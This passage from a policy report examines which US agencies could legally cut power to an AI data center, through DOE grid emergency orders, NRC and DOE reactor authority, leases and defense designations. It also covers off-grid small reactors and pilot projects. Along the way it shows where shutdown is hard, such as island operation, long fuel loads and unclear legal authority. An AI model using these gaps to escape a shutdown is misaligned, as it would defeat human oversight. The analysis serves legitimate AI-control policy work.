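In May 2026 the department used the same section to reach backup equipment on the customer's side of the meter. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued the day after PJM's request, let PJM direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generators and batteries. PJM could give that direction only as a last resort, just before or during the alert level at which it would have to cut off firm customers. The order exempted backup for hospitals, defense sites, water treatment and other critical services, and it expired two days later, on May 20.

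The department had issued similar orders during cold weather in January. In February, sites in Florida ran backup generators under three more such orders (American Public Power Association, 2026). Another order for PJM covered June 30 to July 3 (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026).

In its May letter, PJM had said twice that the order should expressly allow utilities to disconnect data centers from grid power, so that the sites would switch to backup automatically. The order's operative paragraphs don't include that permission, but they let PJM "call upon" the utilities to carry out the order as needed. A utility might argue that this includes disconnecting a data center, and the data center's owner could reply that the department had read PJM's request and chosen different wording.

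Utility Dive points out that the May order would affect only customers with backup generation. So the order could take a campus off the grid only if the campus could keep computing. An order against a dangerous AI system would have to cut the outside supply and also keep the generators off, and the May order does not keep them off.

### Could the section be used to cut off a customer?

The government's best argument starts with the word "delivery". In a shortage, an order to deliver electricity to homes is in effect an order not to deliver it to someone else. PJM, which operates the grid, evidently thought the secretary could authorize disconnections. The May order also covered privately owned generators behind customers' meters, which already required a broad reading of the section. Congress did not define "other causes" and left the remedy to the secretary's judgment.

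A data center's owner would reply that every action on the list supplies electricity. The secretary can require generation, delivery, interchange and transmission, but the section doesn't mention refusing or ending supply. Judges often read a catch-all phrase in light of the specific items before it, and here those items are all problems with the power supply. On that reading, "other causes" might cover a storm or a cyberattack that disables power lines, but not a dangerous product made while electricity is plentiful. The owner could add that states have traditionally regulated service to retail customers.

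Whether a court would uphold an order to disconnect a data center probably depends on whether there is a power shortage. During a shortage, an order disconnecting a 300-megawatt campus to keep homes supplied would have a reasonable chance of surviving, because it would serve the purpose Congress wrote into the law. If the grid had ample power, an order to stop the same campus because of its AI would survive only if a court accepted that an emergency can be unrelated to electricity. No case seems to have tested that argument, and I would not expect a court to accept it outside a war.

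In 2015 Congress added Section 215A to the Federal Power Act, which covers malicious electronic acts that threaten the equipment and networks the grid depends on. Once the President declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore the grid, for up to 15 days at a time. If an AI system on a co-located campus were breaking into utilities' control systems, the secretary could plausibly order the campus cut off. That order would be hard to justify if the system were attacking hospitals rather than the grid.

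### When the government wants the campus off and the reactor on

The officials who might want to cut power to an AI campus work for a government that has committed itself to keeping power plants running. In the May order, energy secretary Chris Wright cited President Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency and an April 2025 executive order on rising demand, including from AI data centers. He also cited an assessment in which the organization that sets US grid reliability standards found PJM at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years. The same grounds would support an order to keep almost any large nuclear plant in the region open. Nuclear law also has its own provisions for compelling a plant to run.

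Disconnecting the campus would satisfy both aims, since the reactor would keep running and the grid could gain the campus's share of the electricity. The conflict becomes serious if the plant's owner won't disconnect the private line to the campus and no agency clearly has the authority to make it do so. The NRC's authority over the reactor would then be the clearest federal authority at the site, but using it to shut the reactor down would remove supply that the energy secretary was trying to protect.

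The NRC could order a reactor to stop while the Department of Energy orders it to generate. The Federal Power Act shields a plant that breaks environmental rules while obeying an emergency order, but it doesn't mention NRC safety orders, and no court appears to have decided which order would prevail. The crew would almost certainly follow the NRC, which licenses each operator personally. If a reactor at Susquehanna stopped this way during a heat wave, PJM might well ask the department to let it call on backup generators at other data centers to replace the lost power.

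## New reactors built for data centers: running without the grid, and licensing outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Today's reactors need the grid for safety, and companies need an NRC license to run them. Developers are now designing small reactors that could supply a data center without a grid connection, and some of the first ones operate under Department of Energy authority instead of an NRC license. Both changes affect who could cut off the power and how.

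By late 2026, developers had started at least five small test reactors, but none appears to have been powering a commercial data center.

### Cooling a reactor without electricity

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed its US460 plant to cool the fuel without pumps, an approach called passive cooling. The plant has six reactor modules, each in its own steel vessel in a shared pool. If the power fails, control rods drop into the core and valves move to their safe positions on their own. Water heated by the fuel rises, transfers its heat to the pool and sinks back to the core to be heated again.

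In *Electric Power*, a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety evaluation of NuScale's reactor design, the agency's staff concluded that safe operation doesn't depend on electricity from the plant or the grid. They therefore found that NuScale could justify an exemption from the rule requiring power supplies both on and off the site. A company that wants to build the plant would still have to show that the exemption applies and that it hasn't changed the design in ways that undermine the exemption.

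The plant still has batteries and backup diesel generators. NRC staff accepted the battery system on the condition that it meet higher quality standards than ordinary equipment, because it helps protect the fuel during disturbances. The NRC approved the design in May 2025, but nobody has built a plant that uses it.

Passive cooling would make cutting the grid connection a much less effective way to stop the reactor. An existing plant that loses all offsite power has to begin shutting down within about a day, while a NuScale plant would have no safety reason for such a limit. But passive cooling would also make a shutdown safer, because an official could order the modules to stop and cut every power line to the site without endangering the fuel.

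### Supplying a campus as an island

To supply a campus without the grid, known as island operation, a reactor has to do more than stay safe when the grid fails. It has to match the campus's demand from moment to moment and restart without outside power. NuScale claims that its modules can keep running when the grid fails, by sending steam around the turbines, and that one module can power the plant's own equipment. Developers of smaller designs, such as Oklo's Aurora and Westinghouse's eVinci, also advertise off-grid operation.

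These are developers' claims about plants that don't exist. The NRC's finding concerns cooling, and it doesn't show that a plant could adjust its output fast enough for an AI campus whose demand jumps by tens of megawatts in a second. A campus running without the grid would probably need large batteries to absorb those swings.

A plant with several modules can keep supplying power when one stops. Six NuScale modules of 77 megawatts produce 462 megawatts, before subtracting the plant's own use. With one module down for refueling, the other five produce 385, and if another trips, the remaining four produce 308. A 300-megawatt campus could therefore keep running through both events, and would run short of power only if at least three modules were stopped.

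A plant designed to keep costs down can have less spare capacity. Epiney and colleagues modeled an off-grid plant with twenty-one reactors. If one stops, the other twenty produce exactly the 1,000 megawatts the data center needs, leaving no reserve for a second failure.

A plant with several reactors can still lose all its power at once if they share other equipment. Aalo Atomics, a Texas company, plans a 50-megawatt "Pod" in which five reactors feed one turbine, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). If that turbine or its generator stopped, the campus would lose all its nuclear power even if all five reactors were working. Each NuScale module, by contrast, has its own turbine.

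Extra modules protect a campus against breakdowns, but a shutdown order can cover all of them because one owner runs them from one site.

### How long the fuel lasts

Most existing US reactors stop every 18 to 24 months to refuel. The new designs vary much more.

| Design | Output of one reactor (MW) | Planned grouping | Time between refuelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale US460 | 77 | Six reactors | About 18 months for each reactor |
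| X-energy Xe-100 | 80 | Four reactors | Refuels while running |
| Oklo Aurora | Up to 75 | Depends on the site | 10 years or more, by the developer's claim |
| Westinghouse eVinci | 5 | Single units or groups | 8 years or more, by the developer's claim |

No US operator has run any of these reactors through a full fuel cycle, so the refueling intervals are all design targets. Oklo's is especially uncertain because the company first advertised decade-long operation for much smaller versions of the Aurora.

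The Xe-100 takes in fresh fuel continuously, in balls about the size of a tennis ball, so it would eventually run down if deliveries stopped. A fuel blockade would barely affect a reactor that ran for ten years on one load.

The government has some influence over who gets fuel. Many advanced reactors need uranium enriched to a higher level than today's plants use, and commercial supplies are small. The Department of Energy has been allocating some from its own stock, and in January 2026 it awarded $2.7 billion to expand US enrichment, according to its *Powering America's AI Future*. Withholding fuel could prevent a reactor from starting, but not if it already had its first load.

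### Reactors that need no NRC license

In 42 U.S.C. 2140, the Atomic Energy Act makes two exceptions to its licensing requirement. One covers reactors that a company builds or runs under contract with the Department of Energy and for the department's account. The other covers reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military purposes under presidential authority.

President Trump signed two executive orders in May 2025 that rely on these exceptions. Executive Order 14301 puts test reactors, which developers build to prove that a design works, under the Department of Energy instead of the NRC, according to a summary of the White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). It also created a pilot program outside the national laboratories, with the goal of starting three reactors by July 4, 2026. The copy of the order on Trump Order Tracker cites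 the exception for reactors that run for the department's account as the program's legal basis.

Executive Order 14299, on national security, directs the Army to set up a program to have a reactor built and operating at a domestic base within three years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). It also directs the energy secretary to choose at least one department site for privately funded reactors, which could power AI data centers. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Nuclear Push to Power AI Data Centers* reports a 30-month deadline, which falls in November 2027, for the first of these reactors.

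A 1974 law, 42 U.S.C. 5842, requires an NRC license for an Energy Department reactor that supplies a utility's grid, or that operates to demonstrate "suitability for commercial application". A reactor that supplied a data center to win over commercial customers might count as such a demonstration. The department could argue that a test reactor is for research, even if someone uses its electricity. No court appears to have decided whether the law requires NRC licenses for the new reactors.

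Companies still expect to need NRC licenses for their commercial plants. Aalo's chief executive said its Pods would power commercial data centers once the NRC had authorized them. According to Nuclear News' *Oklo claims PJM improperly dropped its Virginia project* (2026), Oklo is discussing an application for the Aurora with the NRC, which is auditing the work Oklo did to get the Energy Department's approval. The department's authorization is therefore most likely to cover the first few reactors, not the large campuses that might follow.

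### How far the pilot reactors have got

Four reactors reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, between June 4 and July 4, 2026. POWER lists them as Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, Valar Atomics' Ward 250, Deployable Energy's Unity and Aalo's Critical Test Reactor. All but Ward 250 were at Idaho National Laboratory. Three of the four came through the pilot program, and Deployable Energy's came through a separate department program. Oklo started a fifth reactor, Groves, in Texas in August.

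These four were zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction makes almost no heat. They check the physics of the core, but they don't show that the reactor can generate electricity reliably. For example, Aalo's test reactor has no sodium coolant. The company is testing its sodium equipment separately, in a full-scale model without nuclear fuel.

Valar seems to have gone furthest. POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that its reactor, at a state energy laboratory in Utah, began raising its power after the June test. Its initial power is 100 kilowatts of heat, and Valar says the design can scale to 5 megawatts of electricity. *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026), a newsletter post, reports that the reactor powered a single Nvidia AI chip on July 1. A large AI campus needs hundreds of thousands of times as much power as one chip,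 so the demonstration was more useful as publicity than as evidence that the reactor could supply a campus. Valar and Nvidia also announced a feasibility study for a 30-megawatt data center at the site.

### Who could order such a reactor to stop

The energy secretary has the most direct power over a reactor that the Department of Energy has authorized. Under 10 CFR Part 820, the secretary can issue a compliance order to anyone involved in the department's nuclear activities. The order must identify a situation that violates, or is inconsistent with, the Atomic Energy Act, another nuclear law or the department's nuclear safety requirements. It must also specify the remedy and give reasons.

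A compliance order takes effect immediately unless it sets another date. The company has 15 days to ask the secretary to withdraw or change it, but asking doesn't suspend the order. The secretary reviews the secretary's own order, with no licensing board to hear the dispute as there is at the NRC, so a company that wants an independent review has to go to court.

The secretary, who answers to the President, could therefore stop the reactor in a day without having to persuade any commissioners. The order would still need a nuclear reason. If the reactor were safe and only its customer's AI system were dangerous, the secretary would face much the same legal objection as the NRC.

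The contract might solve that problem. These reactors don't need an NRC license because they run for the department's account, and federal contracts commonly let the government stop work or end the contract for its own convenience. Such a clause would let the secretary do either without finding anything wrong with the reactor. But the department can negotiate different terms with each developer, so some agreements may not have one.

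The department also controls each step before a reactor starts. Valar needed approval of a preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and a final one in April, followed by a readiness review. Energy secretary Chris Wright personally signed the approval for Aalo to load fuel. The department could easily hold back a reactor that hadn't reached full power by refusing the next approval. Once a reactor is running, its operators have to follow safety limits the department has approved, some of which require a shutdown.

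A reactor that the military runs under its own authority is probably the easiest to stop. The Army's reactor office issues permits in place of NRC licenses. Commanders could order a shutdown without having to show that a customer's conduct was a nuclear hazard. A private contractor might be owed money for the lost sales, but it would have little basis for keeping the reactor on.

The NRC can still regulate a reactor on a military base. Oklo's *Emergency Complaint, Request for Fast Track Processing* (2026) mentions that the Air Force chose the company as the intended builder of a reactor at one of its bases. The Air Force planned that project, in Alaska, as a privately owned plant with an NRC license. An official who wanted to stop a reactor would first have to check which agency had authorized it.

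### Federal land and defense designations

The government is also offering land for AI campuses. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It is also working with the investment company SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10,000 megawatts of generation at its Portsmouth site in Ohio. The department calls this the largest planned data center and power complex in the world, but doesn't describe the generation as nuclear.

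As landlord, the department could include a lease clause giving it the right to disconnect the campus. That would be simpler than any of the regulatory routes, because the developer would accept the condition before building. It would also work whether the power came from a reactor or a gas plant.

Executive Order 14299, the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), calls for AI computing at military sites and national laboratories to have power sources that ["cannot be disrupted by external threats"]. Section 4 directs the energy secretary to start designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites, or operated in coordination with them, as critical defense facilities where appropriate. It also classifies the electrical equipment those data centers need, including nuclear plants, as defense critical electric infrastructure.

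Both terms come from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary issue orders in grid security emergencies, including orders to protect this infrastructure. A designated campus would therefore have a stronger claim to emergency help in keeping its power. An official who wanted to disconnect it would have to justify cutting power to a facility the government had called critical to defense.

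The designation wouldn't make a cut illegal, and it might not cover every plant. The statute's definition excludes equipment that belongs to the designated facility's owner or operator, so a reactor might not qualify if the same company owned the data center. An executive order can't change that definition. The order names no data center, and it is unclear whether the department has designated any.

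### Planned campuses

Aalo has begun a second reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, called Project Ascension. Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* reports that the company expects it to produce 10 megawatts and power an on-site data center in 2027. If it does, the data center could be the first in the US to run on a new reactor beside it, and the reactor would probably operate without an NRC license.

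Aalo's schedule looks optimistic. In July 2026 the company had finished the earthwork and was preparing to pour concrete, yet it expected to complete the reactor by the end of the year. It did not plan to commission its sodium test equipment until that fall. The campus would be small, since 10 megawatts could run around 5,000 AI chips at 2 kilowatts each.

Utility Dive reports that Oklo plans a 1,200-megawatt power campus in Pike County, Ohio, the same county as the Portsmouth site, with backing from Meta under a deal reached in January 2026. The campus would need sixteen of Oklo's 75-megawatt Aurora reactors, and the company has not yet run one. In 2022 the NRC denied Oklo's first license application, for a 1.5-megawatt version, but left the company free to apply again.

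Oklo's project in Virginia became public only because the company lost its place in PJM's study process. Oklo had asked to connect 750 megawatts, with 150 from advanced reactors, 300 from fuel cells and 300 from natural gas. A company spokeswoman told Nuclear News that the project was at an early stage and Oklo had made no final investment decision. Oklo hasn't said publicly whether a data center would connect directly to the plant.

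PJM told Oklo in May 2026 to correct six problems with its application, and Oklo says it corrected them. On June 24 a PJM employee posted further concerns on the application website, but according to Oklo the site sent no email about them. PJM withdrew the project on August 3, partly because the plant became unstable after an electrical fault in a simulation. Oklo argued that PJM's guidelines required that simulation only for the fuel cells, which connect through power electronics, not the turbines.

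In late August, Oklo filed a complaint asking FERC to restore the project. In its answer, PJM (2026) acknowledged the government's interest in such projects but warned that reinstating this one would disrupt the schedule for others. FERC denied the complaint on September 24 because Oklo hadn't shown that PJM broke its own rules, according to Troutman Energy Report. In its complaint, Oklo had estimated a delay of at least 14 months, but Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*, gives at least 18.

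The decision keeps the project out of the current study cycle but doesn't prevent Oklo from building it. Delays like this one could encourage developers to try island operation, in which no grid operator would have a say in the campus's power supply.

Stopping both reactors would remove 150 of the 750 megawatts, or 20 percent. The gas turbines and fuel cells could keep supplying the other 600 megawatts, and the NRC would have no authority over them.

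The table separates reactors that have started from those under construction and those that companies have only announced.

| Stage in late 2026 | Project | Planned electrical output | Who authorizes the reactor | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started, low-power testing | Aalo Critical Test Reactor, Idaho | None | Department of Energy | Tests the core |
| Started, raising power | Valar Ward 250, Utah | Up to 5 MW | Department of Energy | Test reactor; 30 MW data center under study |
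| Under construction | Aalo Project Ascension, Idaho | 10 MW | Probably the Department of Energy | On-site data center, planned for 2027 |
| Under construction | Oklo Aurora, Idaho | Up to 75 MW | Department of Energy; Oklo is also in early talks with the NRC | First Aurora plant |
| Under construction | TerraPower Natrium, Wyoming | 345 MW | NRC construction permit, March 2026; operating license still needed | Sells to the grid |
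| Announced | Oklo campus, Ohio | 1,200 MW | Would need an NRC license | Backed by Meta |
| Announced | Oklo project, Virginia | 750 MW, of which 150 nuclear | Would need an NRC license | Not public |
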